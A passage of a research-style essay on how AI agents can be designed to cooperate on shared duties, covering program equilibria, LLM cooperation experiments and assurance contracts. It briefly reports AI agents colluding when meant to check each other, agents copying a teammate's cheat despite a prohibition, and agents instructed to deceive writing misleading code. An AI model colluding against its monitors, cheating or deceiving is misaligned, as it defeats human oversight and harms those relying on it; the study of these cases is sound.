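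Oesterheld's note also shows that the simulating program and DUPOC both contribute when paired with each other, so two firms can cooperate without choosing the same method. When a text matcher is paired with either program, neither side contributes, except that the simulating program still does so with probability ε.

### What conditional programs can achieve

Conditional commitments can support outcomes other than mutual cooperation. *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) proves that in any two-player game, one set of commitment devices is enough to reach every pair of payoffs that is feasible and individually rational. A pair of payoffs is feasible if some mixture of the game's outcomes produces it. It is individually rational if each player gets at least as much as it could secure when the other player tries to minimize its payoff. In the second network game that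 minimum is 1, which a firm can always get by waiting. So every mixture that gives each firm at least 1 can result from some pair of commitments in equilibrium, including very unequal mixtures and the outcome in which both agents always wait.

In the working version of the proof, each player submits a plan, a random number between 0 and 1, and a fallback act. If the plans are the same, the device adds the two numbers, drops any whole part, and uses the result to draw an outcome from the plan. Neither player can bias the draw as long as the other's number is random. If the plans differ, each player carries out its fallback act, which holds the other to its minimum. A player may also choose an act without committing.

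The shared draw matters when players ought to take turns. In one of Kalai and colleagues' examples, two firms each decide whether to enter a market. If both enter, each gets 1, and if only one does, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing. Using a fair joint draw to decide who enters gives each firm an average of 5. Tennenholtz had proved a similar theorem for programs that randomise independently, but the best equal result such programs can reach in this example is 25/9 each (about 2.78), because sometimes both firms enter and sometimes neither does. Agents that share an obligation could use a joint draw to decide which of them takes an outage when one outage is enough.

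The folk theorem shows which outcomes are possible if both players choose the right commitments, but it doesn't help the network agents choose a plan. Kalai and colleagues concede that their construction requires substantial coordination to achieve anything better than the minimum, because the two plans must be identical.

### Three or more programs

Tennenholtz's theorem covers any number of players. Each program compares the other programs' texts with its own in a fixed order, then acts to reduce the payoff of the first player whose text differs as much as possible. This makes text matching more fragile as groups grow. If twenty agents share an obligation and one firm forgets to update its agent, the other nineteen may all stop contributing to punish it.

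Simulation runs into a different problem. Suppose that three agents each contribute outright with probability ε and otherwise simulate both of the others. Every run then starts 2(1 − ε) new runs on average, which is more than one if ε is below 1/2. Let s be the chance that the whole process ends. It ends if the first run stops at once or if both of the runs it starts come to an end, so

s = ε + (1 − ε)s².

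For ε below 1/2, the solution that applies is s = ε/(1 − ε), where s is the probability that the process ever finishes. When ε is 0.1, this probability is 1/9.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives an example in which simulating just one of the other agents, chosen at random, fails. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect and keep 8. Player 1 can either cooperate or punish one of the other two by moving 3 units from that player to the other. If everyone cooperates, each player gets 6. If player 2 defects alone, it gets 11. Punishment by player 1 reduces this to 8, which is still more than 6, but if player 3 also defects in response, player 2 gets 5. Both of the others must therefore respond to deter player 2.

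Player 1 must therefore know whom to punish. If it simulates player 2 and sees a defection, player 2 may have defected unprovoked or in response to player 3's defection in a deeper simulation. If player 1 punishes player 3 by mistake, the real defector gains another 3.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε, and treats that count as the number of rounds already played in an imaginary repeated game. If the count is zero, it makes its opening move. Otherwise it works out the earlier rounds by running every program with the first few numbers removed from the list. The simulated programs get a lower count, so they act as if they were in an earlier round. The process must end because the count falls at each level. Every program can reconstruct the whole imaginary history,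 including who defected first. With a shared list, the programs can support any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than its minimum.

Without a shared list of random numbers, the programs may not agree on which round they are in. Cooper and colleagues prove that simulation then cannot achieve everything that text matching can, though exacthow much it can achieve is still unknown. They also prove a general result for games in which each player's act adds a fixed amount to everyone's payoff, whatever the others do. Their three-player example is such a game, so it has a cooperative equilibrium even without shared random numbers. But joint obligations are rarely like this, because the value of one contribution usually depends on whether the other agents contribute. Firms that want their agents to simulate one another should therefore set up a shared source of random numbers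 in advance.

### Judging a partner by its similarity

An agent may know something about its partner without having the partner's code. For example, two firms might learn only that their agents run on the same family of models. In *Similarity-Based Cooperative Equilibrium* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues study games of this kind. As Duclaux and colleagues describe them, each program sees one number that measures how similar the two programs are, and cooperates with a probability that depends on that number.

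A simple case shows how good the measure has to be. Suppose that both network agents receive the same verdict, "similar" or "different", and that they isolate only if it is "similar". Two copies receive this verdict with probability a, so each firm expects 3a + (1 − a) = 1 + 2a. If one firm secretly substitutes an agent that always waits, and this agent passes as similar with probability b, the firm expects 5b + (1 − b) = 1 + 4b. The substitution is unprofitable only if

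a ≥ 2b.

If real copies pass 90 percent of the time, an agent that always waits must pass no more than 45 percent of the time.

Comparing the code line by line would fail this test badly, since changing one word can turn an agent that contributes into one that waits. The measure has to reflect what the agents would do. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that if every firm can change its agent's conduct without changing what the other agent sees, conditional programs achieve nothing beyond the original game. This point matters most for verification. A good measure still tolerates rewording, and an agent can use it without understanding its partner's code.

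### Programs and duties

Under the readiness rule that follows from Aas's Simple Obligation, an agent should contribute once it is certain enough that the others will. The table compares this rule with what three of the programs do, assuming that DUPOC's search limit is high enough.

| The partner | Text matcher | DUPOC | Simulating program, ε = 0.1 | Readiness rule, if certain about the partner |
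| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An exact copy | Contributes | Contributes | Contributes | Contribute |
| A reworded copy | Waits | Contributes | Contributes | Contribute |
| Always contributes | Waits | Contributes | Contributes | Contribute |
| Never contributes | Waits | Waits | Contributes one time in ten | Wait |

The text matcher is the worst fit. When its partner always contributes, it takes the benefit and leaves the partner with nothing. It also does badly in the first network game, where both firms care about the overall result. If B always isolates and A's text matcher waits, the result is worth 0 when it could have been 10. Under Regan's theory, A avoids this mistake by doing whatever is best given B's conduct.

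DUPOC comes closest to the readiness that Aas requires, with proof as its standard of certainty. Critch and colleagues describe how two institutions could cooperate similarly. Each adopts policies under which it will cooperate once it knows that the other will, lets the other inspect those policies, and signs a statement predicting that both will cooperate. The statement isn't binding, but the policies would make it true. This closely resembles Aas's readiness and includes a way to show it. Critch and colleagues only suggest this approach, because it relies on a simpler proof of Löb's theorem that they had only conjectured.

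Proof is a stricter standard than Aas's "sufficiently certain", though. If B has isolated its half in every past incident but runs on a neural network, A may have excellent evidence that B will do so again, but no proof. DUPOC would then wait, whereas the readiness rule would have A contribute. Critch and colleagues partly relax the standard with a program that still needs a proof, but only that its partner will contribute with at least a given probability. If it finds one, it contributes with that probability itself. Two copies set to 0.95 both contribute at least 90 percent of the time.

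DUPOC also just waits when its search runs out, and does nothing to resolve the uncertainty. Aas's duty includes helping with signalling and organisation, so an agent that cannot read its partner's program should ask for a clearer version or send a message. DUPOC does give other firms a reason to write programs it can read, since it cooperates only with those.

The simulating program requires less certainty, since with a small probability ε it contributes without checking the other program. In the first network game, if B always waits, the result is worth 6(1 − ε) on average, or 5.4 when ε is 0.1, while A could have secured 6 by waiting. But the unchecked contributions also give each simulation a known chance of being the last, whereas Regan's procedure P does not tell two agents when to stop checking. A long chain of simulations can still miss a deadline, so a designer has to choose what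 the agent does then.

These programs also provide some of the evidence about willing partners that P presupposes. In Schwenkenbecher's two-button case, the people are in separate rooms and cannot find out about each other. Two agents with access to each other's programs could, and both could press their buttons without exchanging a message, even if one agent pressing alone would injure the victim.

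However, under P, an agent also checks its partner's reasoning, and a simulation shows only what the partner does. If B isolates its half because of an error about its own firm's accounts, A's simulation shows B contributing, so A contributes too. That is enough for this incident, but B may act differently once someone corrects the error. A proof search does inspect the partner's code, but DUPOC accepts any proof that the partner will contribute, whatever the partner's reason.

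None of the programs works out what the agents ought to do together. P looks for the best plan for everyone in the group, while DUPOC has only the labels "contribute" and "wait" and depends on its designer to attach the first to the right act. If the designer leaves out the third firm's backup line, two copies of DUPOC will reliably cause an outage without stopping the leak. If "contribute" means hiding the leak from the firms' staff, they will hide it just as reliably. Duclaux and colleagues study cooperation because agents can cooperate in harmful acts like this. In their experiments, mutual cooperation represents collusion between AI agents that are supposed to check each other. Agents that knew more about each other's programs could generally sustain more collusion.

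## Language-model agents with stated or learned conditions

Most AI agents in use are language models that follow instructions in ordinary prose, and a partner cannot prove how they will behave as it could with a short program. A designer might therefore write the condition for contributing in plain language, or train the model to act on it. A language model following a written rule can recognise the same promise in different words, which a text matcher cannot do. Training may still work in situations that written instructions don't cover, but it leaves no text for a partner to read.

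The evidence for this approach mixes three claims. A model may state a conditional rule when asked what it would do, follow such a rule when its instructions contain one, or behave conditionally without being given one. Agent A might explain that it should isolate its half of the network if B will, and then keep its half open. It might also obey a written rule to that effect but behave differently without one.

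### Nine written rules and an interpreter

In the dictator game, one player divides some money and the other has to accept the result. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), each player submits a short written strategy. The dictator can either share 60 units equally or take them all, and the decision may depend on the recipient's text. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both texts and applies the dictator's strategy.

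Glass values an amount v at ln(1 + v), so extra units matter less to a player who already has many. Sharing gives each player ln 31, or about 3.43, while taking gives the dictator ln 61, or about 4.11, and the recipient nothing. Sharing therefore lowers the dictator's value by 0.68 and raises the recipient's by about five times as much. A player gains overall from sharing with five others if this persuades one more dictator to share with it.

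Each strategy met every strategy, including a copy of itself, in both roles. The table counts the decisions out of nine.

| Strategy | Shares if the recipient ... | Shares with | Receives from | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mirror | would share with it | 8 | 8 | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | cooperates, but only with cooperators | 3 | 7 | 59.01 |
| Chivalry | would share with someone who always shares | 5 | 7 | 57.65 |
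| Conditional cooperator | shares with other conditional cooperators | 7 | 7 | 56.30 |
| Anti-exploiter | seems kind or cooperative | 8 | 7 | 55.62 |
| Universalizability | would share with its own copies | 8 | 7 | 55.62 |
| Intelligence | bases its decisions on whom it faces | 7 | 6 | 52.86 |
| Generous | (always shares) | 9 | 5 | 48.08 |
| Selfish | (never shares) | 0 | 1 | 40.43 |

Glass recalls a 2013 open tournament where programs could read each other's code, and the top three finishers ignored that code and played randomly. In the current tournament, the conditional rules beat both unconditional ones, but the order at the top depends heavily on who else entered. Mirror beat Cooperation coalition by only 0.05, and without Chivalry the same decisions would have put Cooperation coalition ahead by 2.7. Glass accepts that no strategy is best against all possible opponents, since someone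 could always write an opponent that recognises a given strategy and treats it badly.

### How the interpreter breaks the circle

Mirror's rule is "share if and only if the other would share with me". Two Mirrors that meet can follow this rule by both sharing or by both taking, but the interpreter chose sharing. The network agents' "if and only if" rule also allows both outcomes.

Glass publishes the interpreter's reasoning for Mirror's meeting with Universalizability. This meeting raises the same problem because Universalizability's decision depends on how copies of Mirror would treat one another. The model compared Mirror to tit for tat, called it cooperative by nature, and concluded that the copies would share. Glass concedes that logic doesn't require this answer; the model supplied what the author of such a rule probably meant.

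That is useful, but it means that part of the disposition comes from the interpreter and not from the text. If two firms used different interpreters, cooperation would depend on both interpreters filling the gap in the same way. There is some evidence that they would, since GPT-5.6 Sol's decisions matched the original ones in 79 of 81 cases and Claude Fable 5's matched in 78. None of the mismatches involved Mirror. They were over classifications, such as whether Intelligence's rule counts as a form of reciprocity.

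A designer could make the choice instead of leaving it to the interpreter. Adding "if each of us would isolate provided that the other does, isolate" to the rule would have roughly the same effect as Goodin's second clause.

The experiment is good evidence that language models can apply one written rule to another. It is weaker evidence that an agent would follow such a rule in its own work, because the interpreter was a referee with nothing to gain, and its prompt told it to follow only the dictator's strategy. Players also could not publish one rule and act on another, since the published text determined the decision. Many of Vaid's agents copied a teammate's cheat despite a written prohibition, which shows that instructions do not always determine what an agent does.

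A rule can also be too loose for anyone to tell whether an agent followed it. In *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), a study of simulated societies, the prompt gives each agent a "cooperation tendency" between 0 and 1, with instructions that the tendency does not rigidly determine decisions and that the agent may adjust to what others contribute, expect and approve of. Almost any contribution is compatible with those instructions. They may suit a simulation of social life, but they would give a partner little basis for relying on the agent.

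### Two rules about unconditional givers

Cooperation coalition and Chivalry both reward cooperators and punish takers, but Cooperation coalition also takes from Generous, because unconditional sharing rewards Selfish. Chivalry protects Generous by treating each recipient as that recipient would treat someone who always shares.

When the two meet, Chivalry takes from Cooperation coalition because it works out that Cooperation coalition would take from an innocent giver. Cooperation coalition takes in return because it counts anyone who won't share with it as selfish. Their combined payoff over the two rounds is 8.2, compared with 13.7 if they had shared.

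Glass also simulated populations in which better-scoring strategies became more common. Under strong selection, about 80 percent of 2,000 random starting mixtures ended with equal shares of Mirror, Cooperation coalition and Conditional cooperator, and almost no Generous players. In the rest, Chivalry was common at the end and Generous survived. Total welfare differed by only 0.3 percent between the two outcomes, so the two strategies punish each other over a choice that hardly affects total welfare. Glass concludes that two players can both be conditional cooperators with moral motives and still fail to cooperate.

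Cooperation coalition's rule would work badly for a joint obligation. If B always isolated its half of the network, A would keep its own half open to punish B for being too generous, and the records would keep leaking. An agent that withholds a share in Glass's game at least keeps the money, whereas A's refusal in the first network game only reduces the payoff from 10 to 0.

### Models that write the programs

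Language models can also write conditional programs, which then run exactly as written. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models understand such programs. They asked models whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names and comments, and 84 percent when they scrambled nearly every name in the code.

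This shows that the models were not just recognising famous strategies by name, but not that they can identify a conditional disposition. The partner in the test never defects, so a program that always cooperates and one that retaliates would both get the label "cooperative".

In a second experiment, agents built on the Kimi-K2 model wrote programs for ten successive matches. Each match lasted ten rounds, and before the next match each agent could read the program its opponent had just used. The programs could also read each other while running. Some agents were told to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. They played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains one point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's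 colour, the other player loses two points.

The agents wrote different programs depending on the goal they were given. Agents with the cooperative goal mostly wrote defences against the opponent's previous program and sometimes copied its logic. Those with the deceptive goal tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they made much use of feints, code that seemed designed to mislead a reader. Another language model, GPT-4o, classified the programs with access to each agent's private description of its strategy, which made the task easier than it would have been for an opponent reading only the code.

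Deception brought only moderate gains, and agents of every type generally scored best against cooperative ones. The programs also examined each other's code less after the first match. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents moved towards simple variants of tit for tat, which respond to the opponent's past moves rather than to what its program would do. Such programs are of little use in an emergency where each agent acts once.

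Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated populations in which the more successful types spread. Plain payoff maximisers took over in the Coin Game. In the prisoner's dilemma, an all-cooperative population and an all-deceptive one were both stable. The starting mixture decided which type won, so the cooperative instructions could persist there if enough agents had them to begin with.

Lin and colleagues proposed replacing unreadable network parameters with code, and used o4-mini to write policies that respond to other policies. The model receives the partner's code, writes a program, and revises it using error messages and scores. Then the roles switch, and the model rewrites the partner's program in response. In three games where both players receive the same payoff, the programs quickly reached the best joint result. One was the Climbing Game, where the best pair of actions gives each player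 11 points and a mismatch can make each lose 30. In a harder task, where two agents had to reach food and pick it up together, results varied widely from one revision to the next.

The finished program does not read its partner's code, and depends on the partner only because the model saw that code while writing the program. If B's firm later changes its program, A's will behave as before until someone has it rewritten, so firms that rely on this method would have to repeat the process after every update. The method produces a good response to a known partner, but the disposition to respond belongs to the whole system that rewrites the code rather than to the program itself.

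### What models do without a written rule

It is hard to isolate a disposition that a model was not told to have, because every prompt gives the model some information. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximise their own points in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game. In a public goods game, contributions benefit the whole group, but each player does better by keeping its own money. When the models played once with no further arrangements, the five newer ones nearly always defected. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in three of the games.

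The researchers then added arrangements that can make cooperation worthwhile. Players could meet the same partner repeatedly, or meet new partners whose records they could see. They could let a mediator act for them under a published plan that depended on which other players had also delegated, or they could agree on payments tied to each other's actions. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, first in an even mixture of models and then after better-scoring models had spread.

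| Arrangement | Even mixture | After better-scoring models spread |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated play with one partner | 59% | 99% |
| New partners, with their past games shown | 32% | Not measured |
| The same, with their past partners' games too | 23% | Not measured |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

The mediator is the closest match to the readiness rule because it can contribute on an agent's behalf if the others have also delegated. But the mediator's plan contains the condition, so the agent only needs to recognize that delegating is in its interest. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to recognize this.

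With changing partners, the models' behavior did depend on what others had done. They defected 80 to 100 percent of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. But they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record, which is not what one would expect from a conditional cooperator.

Glass suggests that models that defect against an unknown opponent may cooperate once they can read its policy. This is plausible, but the two studies don't establish it, because the models in *CoopEval* were playing to earn points, while Glass's interpreter was applying someone else's rule. A fair test would give the *CoopEval* players each other's written strategies and keep their goal the same.

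Earlier work attributed low cooperation to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) ran a 15-round public goods game with seven agents without giving them a goal. Each agent received 20 tokens per round and could join a group that allowed rewards and punishments or one that did not. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about the same as people in a similar experiment (18.3). OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4 on average, and in 69 percent of cases it gave no more than a quarter of its tokens.

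Reasoning did not always have this effect. The o3-mini model never gave that little at its medium reasoning setting, but it did so 30 percent of the time in a single run at its high setting. Tewolde and colleagues later found that newer models without extended reasoning also defect. Those models were told to maximise points, which may partly explain the result, so neither study shows how much reasoning contributes.

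*Cooperation Without Adaptation* varied both the instructions and the stakes. Six players with 40 units each could put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool fell short of 120, or 20 per player, everyone lost their remaining money with probability p. If the others together provide 100, a player who adds 20 keeps 20 for certain, while one who adds nothing keeps 40(1 − p) on average. Adding 20 is therefore at least as good on average if p is 0.5 or more.

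Four of the five models contributed roughly an equal share at every risk above zero. Four also contributed when the risk was zero and contributing could not benefit them. Removing moral language from the prompt did not change this. When the prompt said that only the player's own cash mattered, most models contributed less at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna went from giving little at low risk to giving an equal share at high risk.

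In separate conversations, the researchers also asked the models whether they would earn more on average by contributing and reaching the target or by giving nothing and missing it. Several answered correctly and changed their answer as the risk rose, but kept contributing the same amount. These models stated the right condition without acting on it, so their answers were a poor guide to their conduct. Their choices may have reflected an aim other than money, since the basic prompt did not give them a goal.

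### Asking for the whole schedule

To identify conditional cooperators, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) asked people in *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?* how much they would contribute to a public good for each possible average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20 tokens. About half gave more as the others gave more, and about a third were free riders. Some people follow a hump-shaped pattern, which *Partial exploiters sustain cooperation* (2026) describes as giving more as the others' contributions rise to around half of the maximum, and then giving less.

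The experimenters picked one member of each group at random and used that person's contribution schedule to set their actual contribution, so careless answers could cost money. A language model's answer in one conversation does not bind it in the next, so a comparable experiment would have to carry out the model's schedule or check it against the model's later choices.

Researchers can also infer a schedule from repeated play. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025) did this for people in 134 Honduran villages. It classified 48.4 percent as conditional cooperators and 8.5 percent as free riders, while 40 percent fitted none of its types. The share of conditional cooperators is close to the 2001 figure, but the share of free riders is much lower. It is hard to say why, because the populations and methods both differ.

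*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) describes a similar method for comparing people with language models. The method groups an agent's decisions by what the agent did in the previous round and how many of its neighbours cooperated in that round, then calculates how often the agent cooperated in each group. This can reveal a rule that nobody wrote down, as long as the neighbours' behaviour varies enough.

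In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) asked for schedules directly by telling Qwen 2.5 models the others' average contribution and recording each model's response. The models also played a ten-round public goods game. People's contributions usually decline in such games, but the models' stayed flat or rose at every model size. The models cooperated more when the game had no fixed end, yet they did not defect in the last round when they knew which round it was. Teo concludes that they pick a level of play to suit the type of game and stick to it.

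Flat contributions alone would not prove that agents ignore one another. Suppose four identical agents each give 10 tokens in the first round, then match the average of what the others gave in the previous round. They will give 10 every time, just like agents who ignore one another, so the schedule is needed to tell the difference. If each agent instead gives only 90 percent of the others' average, contributions fall to about 3.9 by the tenth round.

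Teo found that models with instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, started with higher contributions than models without it. This is evidence that training can make a model more generous, but a readiness rule requires generosity that depends on the others. Tewolde and colleagues note that both prompts and training work only if the users or developers want their agents to cooperate.

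### Self-interest and shared duties

Most of these experiments measure how an agent trades its own payoff against the group's. An agent that defects after being told to maximise its own points is following its instructions, and it might behave differently if told to help the others stop a leak. Sharing in the dictator game also helps the recipient whatever anyone else does, so it lacks the structure of a joint obligation.

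Games with a common goal are closer to a shared obligation, but agents can fail in them for reasons other than conflicting interests. Tewolde and colleagues included a stag hunt, in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but each can instead hunt alone for a smaller reward. As in the first network game, the best outcome is an equilibrium, but GPT-5.2 regularly failed to choose the stag.

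The shared pool is closer still, because no player can supply 120 units from a stock of 40. In some games, *Cooperation Without Adaptation* placed a model beside five scripted partners that never contributed. Every model still contributed something. This is understandable in the first round, when a player cannot know what its partners will do, but two models kept contributing after the result was settled. The readiness rule does not require this, but in a group of its own copies, such a model would look like an ideal partner.

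The same game could test a written condition with little extra work. The researchers would add the readiness rule to the prompt, tell the agents that they share a duty to fill the pool, and keep the scripted partners. An agent that follows the rule should contribute when its partners reliably contribute their share and stop when they never contribute.

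## Contracts that bind only if enough others sign

Some models in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* stated the right condition for contributing and then contributed the same amount whether or not it held. A contract can include the condition in its terms, which is more reliable than leaving the agent to apply it. Suppose agents A and B can each sign a pledge to isolate their half of the network, and the pledges take effect only if both sign. A then needs to know whether B has signed and whether someone will enforce the pledges, but nothing about B's program, training or motives.

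In the second network game, a firm that signs gets 3 if the other firm also signs and 1 if it doesn't, while a firm that refuses gets 1 either way. Even a firm that cares only about its own payoff therefore loses nothing by signing.

### Pledge, threshold, deadline and refund

Economists call this an assurance contract. Each party pledges money or an action, and an organiser sets a threshold and a deadline. If the pledges reach the threshold in time, they become binding. Otherwise the organiser returns any money and releases everyone. Most crowdfunding sites work this way.

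Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, analysed the contract using the example of neighbours who want a streetlight. Each neighbour offers a sum of their choice, and a collector buys the light if the offers cover its cost and returns the money if they don't. Suppose the light costs 1 and two neighbours each value it at 0.6. Both offering 0.5 is an equilibrium, in which neither gains by changing their offer, since offering less would lose the light and offering more would waste money. But both offering nothing is also an equilibrium, because neither would pay the whole cost alone.

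Bagnoli and Lipman argue that the second equilibrium is implausible. Nobody has a reason to offer more than 0.6, because the collector might accept. But if the other neighbour never offers more than 0.6, an offer below 0.4 can never complete the sum, so a neighbour has nothing to lose by offering a little more than 0.4. They prove, for any number of neighbours, that the equilibria that survive this reasoning and are robust to small mistakes always fund a light that is worth more than it costs.

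The proof assumes that everyone knows what the light is worth to everyone else, and it covers only projects that either happen or don't. Suppose the neighbours could buy two lights. Each values the first at 1 and the second at 0.7, and one light costs 1 while both cost 2.3. If they raise 2.3, one of them has paid more than 1. That neighbour could pay 1 less and lose only the second light, which is worth 0.7. Bagnoli and Lipman solve this by collecting for one light at a time. Agents that can partly meet their obligation, for example by slowing a leak before stopping it, might also need a series of contracts.

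### Ten firms and one repair

Kling's *High Fixed Costs and Public Goods* quotes an example from the economist Alexander Tabarrok. A project costs $800 and is worth $100 to each of ten people, so they all gain if each pays $80. Suppose the ten are firms on a shared network, the project is a joint repair, and the contract takes effect only if all ten sign. The table shows one firm's gain.

| The firm's choice | The other nine all sign | At least one other refuses |
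| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 |
| Sign a plain assurance contract | $20 | $0 |
| Sign one that pays signers $5 if it fails | $20 | $5 |

Signing the plain contract is weakly dominant, meaning it is never worse than refusing and sometimes better, but this is a fragile reason to sign. Of the 1,024 possible combinations of signing and refusing, 1,013 include at least two refusals. Each of those is an equilibrium, because no firm can change the result alone. If signing also costs $1 in legal fees, a firm that expects another to refuse does better to refuse too, which can lead the rest to expect refusals and refuse as well.

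*The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) added the payment in the last row. An entrepreneur offers the contract and promises to pay each signer a small sum if too few firms sign. Signing is then strictly dominant, because a firm does better by signing than by refusing, whatever the other firms do. If all ten firms understand this, they all sign and the entrepreneur never has to pay. The entrepreneur could charge each firm just under $100 and keep almost $200, although competition between entrepreneurs would push the price down towards $80.

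The failure payment must be larger than the cost of signing, but not too large. If it were $30, nine signers would collect $270 when the tenth refused, which is more than the $200 that all ten gain from the repair. The nine could then pay the tenth to refuse. With ten firms, any payment above about $22 makes this possible.

Signing is also dominant only for firms that value the repair at more than their $80 share. If one firm values it at $50, that firm loses $30 whenever the contract succeeds, so it may refuse even though the repair is worth $950 to the group. Under Bagnoli and Lipman's version, this firm could offer $35 and the others $85 each, which would cover the $800 cost. But the firms would have to know or guess one another's values to choose these amounts.

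### When six signatures are enough

Now suppose any six firms can carry out the repair at $80 each, everyone benefits, and the contract takes effect once six firms sign. The failure payment is still $5.

| How many of the other nine sign | Gain from signing | Gain from refusing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four or fewer | $5 | $0 |
| Exactly five | $20 | $0 |
| Six or more | $20 | $100 |

A firm that expects six others to sign does better by refusing, so free-riding returns. If each firm simply signs or refuses, the contract still succeeds in every equilibrium, with exactly six firms signing and the other four getting the repair for free. But there are 210 ways to choose the six, and every firm would rather be one of the four that don't sign.

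If nothing distinguishes the firms, each may end up signing with the same probability. In equilibrium, this probability makes a firm indifferent between signing and refusing. With a failure payment of F, that requires

20 × P(exactly five others sign) + F × P(four or fewer) = 80 × P(six or more).

Without a failure payment, each firm signs about 25 percent of the time and the contract succeeds only 2 percent of the time. A payment of $5 raises these figures to 39 and 15 percent. A payment of $20 raises them to 47 and 31 percent, but most attempts still fail.

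The contract can require more signatures than the number of firms the repair needs. For example, it could require all ten firms to sign, choose six by lot to do the work, and charge every firm $48. A firm that refused would then void the contract and lose its own gain of $52. However, if each firm has an independent 5 percent chance of missing the deadline, all ten sign only about 60 percent of the time.

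Tabarrok also shows that signing is a dominant strategy at any threshold if only signers can use the finished project. This works for a bridge with a toll gate. It would be a poor way to fulfill a duty to the customers whose records are leaking, because they did nothing to deserve exclusion.

A further problem is that the entrepreneur may not know how much each member values the project. Tabarrok considers a large group whose members' valuations are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, where the entrepreneur knows only this distribution. Even if the project costs nothing, the most profitable contract requires about half the members to sign and succeeds only half the time. According to a LessWrong post, *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, such contracts are unlikely to raise much money when it is hard to find many people who value a project above some minimum. The post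 suggests that advanced AI could help by predicting what agents value, which would be easier if the agents' code were open source.

### Refund bonuses in the laboratory

Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, tested failure payments on students in groups of ten. Each group had two minutes to fund two projects at once. Each project cost 300 experimental dollars, and each member privately valued it at between 20 and 100. The members' combined value for a project always exceeded its cost. Members could add to their pledges but not withdraw them.

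| What contributors got if the project failed | Projects funded | Average shortfall when a project failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A refund | 43.5% | 86 |
| A refund plus 20% of everything they had pledged | 60.5% | 29 |
| A refund plus 20% of what they had pledged in the first minute | 67.0% | 50 |

Both bonuses improved on the plain refund, though the difference between the two bonuses may be due to chance. In failed projects, 22 percent of members had pledged nothing when there was no bonus, compared with about 8 percent when there was one. When pledges earned the bonus at any time, many people waited until the final seconds, and some groups then just missed the target. The early bonus led to earlier pledges, and people kept pledging after it expired.

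The experiment also shows that people's dispositions still matter under a contract. Cason and colleagues prove that early pledges should not affect a project's chance of success if people respond only to what they can still gain or lose, since nobody pays until the target is met. But in the groups without a bonus, people whose partners had pledged little in the first minute were less likely to pledge in the second. Cason and colleagues attribute this to conditional cooperation, with people seeing a slow start as free-riding.

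*Breaking Ground* (2026), a post by Tabarrok on the blog Marginal Revolution, reports an experiment closer to the six-signature case. A sale required several owners to agree, and an owner who held out could earn more. In the second half of the sessions, a refund bonus raised the number of sales by 35 percent and nearly doubled how often the group reached its threshold.

Refunds do not always matter this much. In *No Refund, No Problem* (2025), almost every group reached its threshold, and automatic refunds raised contributions only slightly. Contributions in that game produced some benefit even below the threshold, so a contributor risked less by going first. In the network leak, by contrast, isolating only one half achieves nothing.

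*Signaling Quality* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2025) shows that offering a bonus can also signal that a project is sound. An organiser who expects the project to fail has more to lose by promising to pay a bonus if it fails.

### Letting each agent name its condition

An assurance contract sets one threshold for everyone. *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018) describes a mechanism that lets each agent choose its own threshold. In the version that Reischmann (2015) tested in *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*, each agent submits a message of the form "I will contribute if at least k others do". A computer then finds the largest group whose members' conditions all hold, and those agents must contribute.

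Suppose that five agents submit the conditions 2, 2, 2, 4 and "never". The five cannot all contribute, because one refuses. Four cannot contribute either, because the fourth agent requires four others and would have only three. The first three can, because each has two partners, so the computer picks them.

If A and B each submit "I will isolate if at least one other does", their conditions allow both to isolate or both to wait. The computer has both isolate, whereas the rule "contribute if and only if the other does" leaves that choice open. Neither agent has to go first or interpret the other's rule.

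In Reischmann's experiment, groups of five people played 20 rounds. In each round, every player could keep 10 points or invest them, and each investment gave each of the five players 6 points. A player who invested alone therefore lost 4 points, but if everyone invested, each player ended the round with 30 points instead of 10. Some groups used the conditional messages, while others could only choose whether to invest.

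| Average share investing in later rounds | Conditional messages | Plain choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone benefits from investments and knows it | 93% | 60% |
| Each player has a 20% chance of not benefiting, and only that player knows | 81% | 53% |

The figures in the bottom row cover only the players who benefited. Contributions fell over time under the plain choice, but not under the conditional messages. With private information, however, cooperation in the conditional groups broke down sharply at the end, because some players tried to free-ride on a settled arrangement and the others' conditions no longer held.

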